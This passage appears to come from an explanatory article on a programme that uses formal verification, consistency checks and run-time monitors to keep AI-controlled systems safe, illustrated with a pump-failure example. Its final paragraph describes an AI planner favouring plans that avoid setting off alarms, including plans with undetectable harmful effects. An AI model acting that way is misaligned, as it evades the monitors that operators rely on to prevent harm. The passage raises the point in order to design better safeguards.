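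Ammann, who directed the programme by May 2026, reports that it moved £18 million from machine learning to its toolkit. She says a second reason for the new direction was that an international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now starts with cybersecurity, where verified software components from an earlier American project called HACMS withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real systems, including a helicopter with a crew.

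Software is a good place to start because engineers design its levels to correspond to one another, and digital circuits remove small errors before they spread. Ammann plans to move on to hardware, then to physical systems such as energy and transport networks. For some of these systems, a certificate would cover a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller working together.

For scientific models of climate, epidemics or the economy, she suggests "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency", which is a much weaker requirement. A consistency check might test whether two parts of a model define a quantity in the same way. Such a check could have exposed the confusion over the gap between tubes at San Onofre, but not the in-plane vibration, which both programs left out. Consistency also gives little protection against a planner, since the pump model with a single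 failure rate is consistent and still leads the AI system to buy cracked pumps.

### Checking the model while the system runs

Ammann's programme also plans to develop run-time monitoring as an extra layer of defence. A monitor would check whether new observations fit the mathematical model of the environment and alert people to anomalies that might affect safety. Dalrymple and colleagues also want people to be able to monitor a world model's assumptions during use, because they may hold only some of the time.

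Suppose the plant runs 100 of the cheap pumps. The model predicts an average of one failure a week, but if all the pumps are cracked, the true average in the first week is ten. An alarm that goes off at five failures in a week would give a false warning about one week in 300 if the model were right. It would have a 98% chance of detecting the cracked batch in the first week, but about ten pumps would have failed by the end of that week. If the plant relied on a single pump, the accident might be the first observation to contradict the model.

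Operators can get an earlier warning by measuring something that changes before the harm occurs, such as a pump's vibration. But if alarms interrupt the AI system's task, the search will favour plans that don't set them off, including plans that cause changes the sensors can't detect. A proof that relies on the monitor must therefore show that, for every permitted plan, the alarm comes early enough for the backup controller to prevent the harm.
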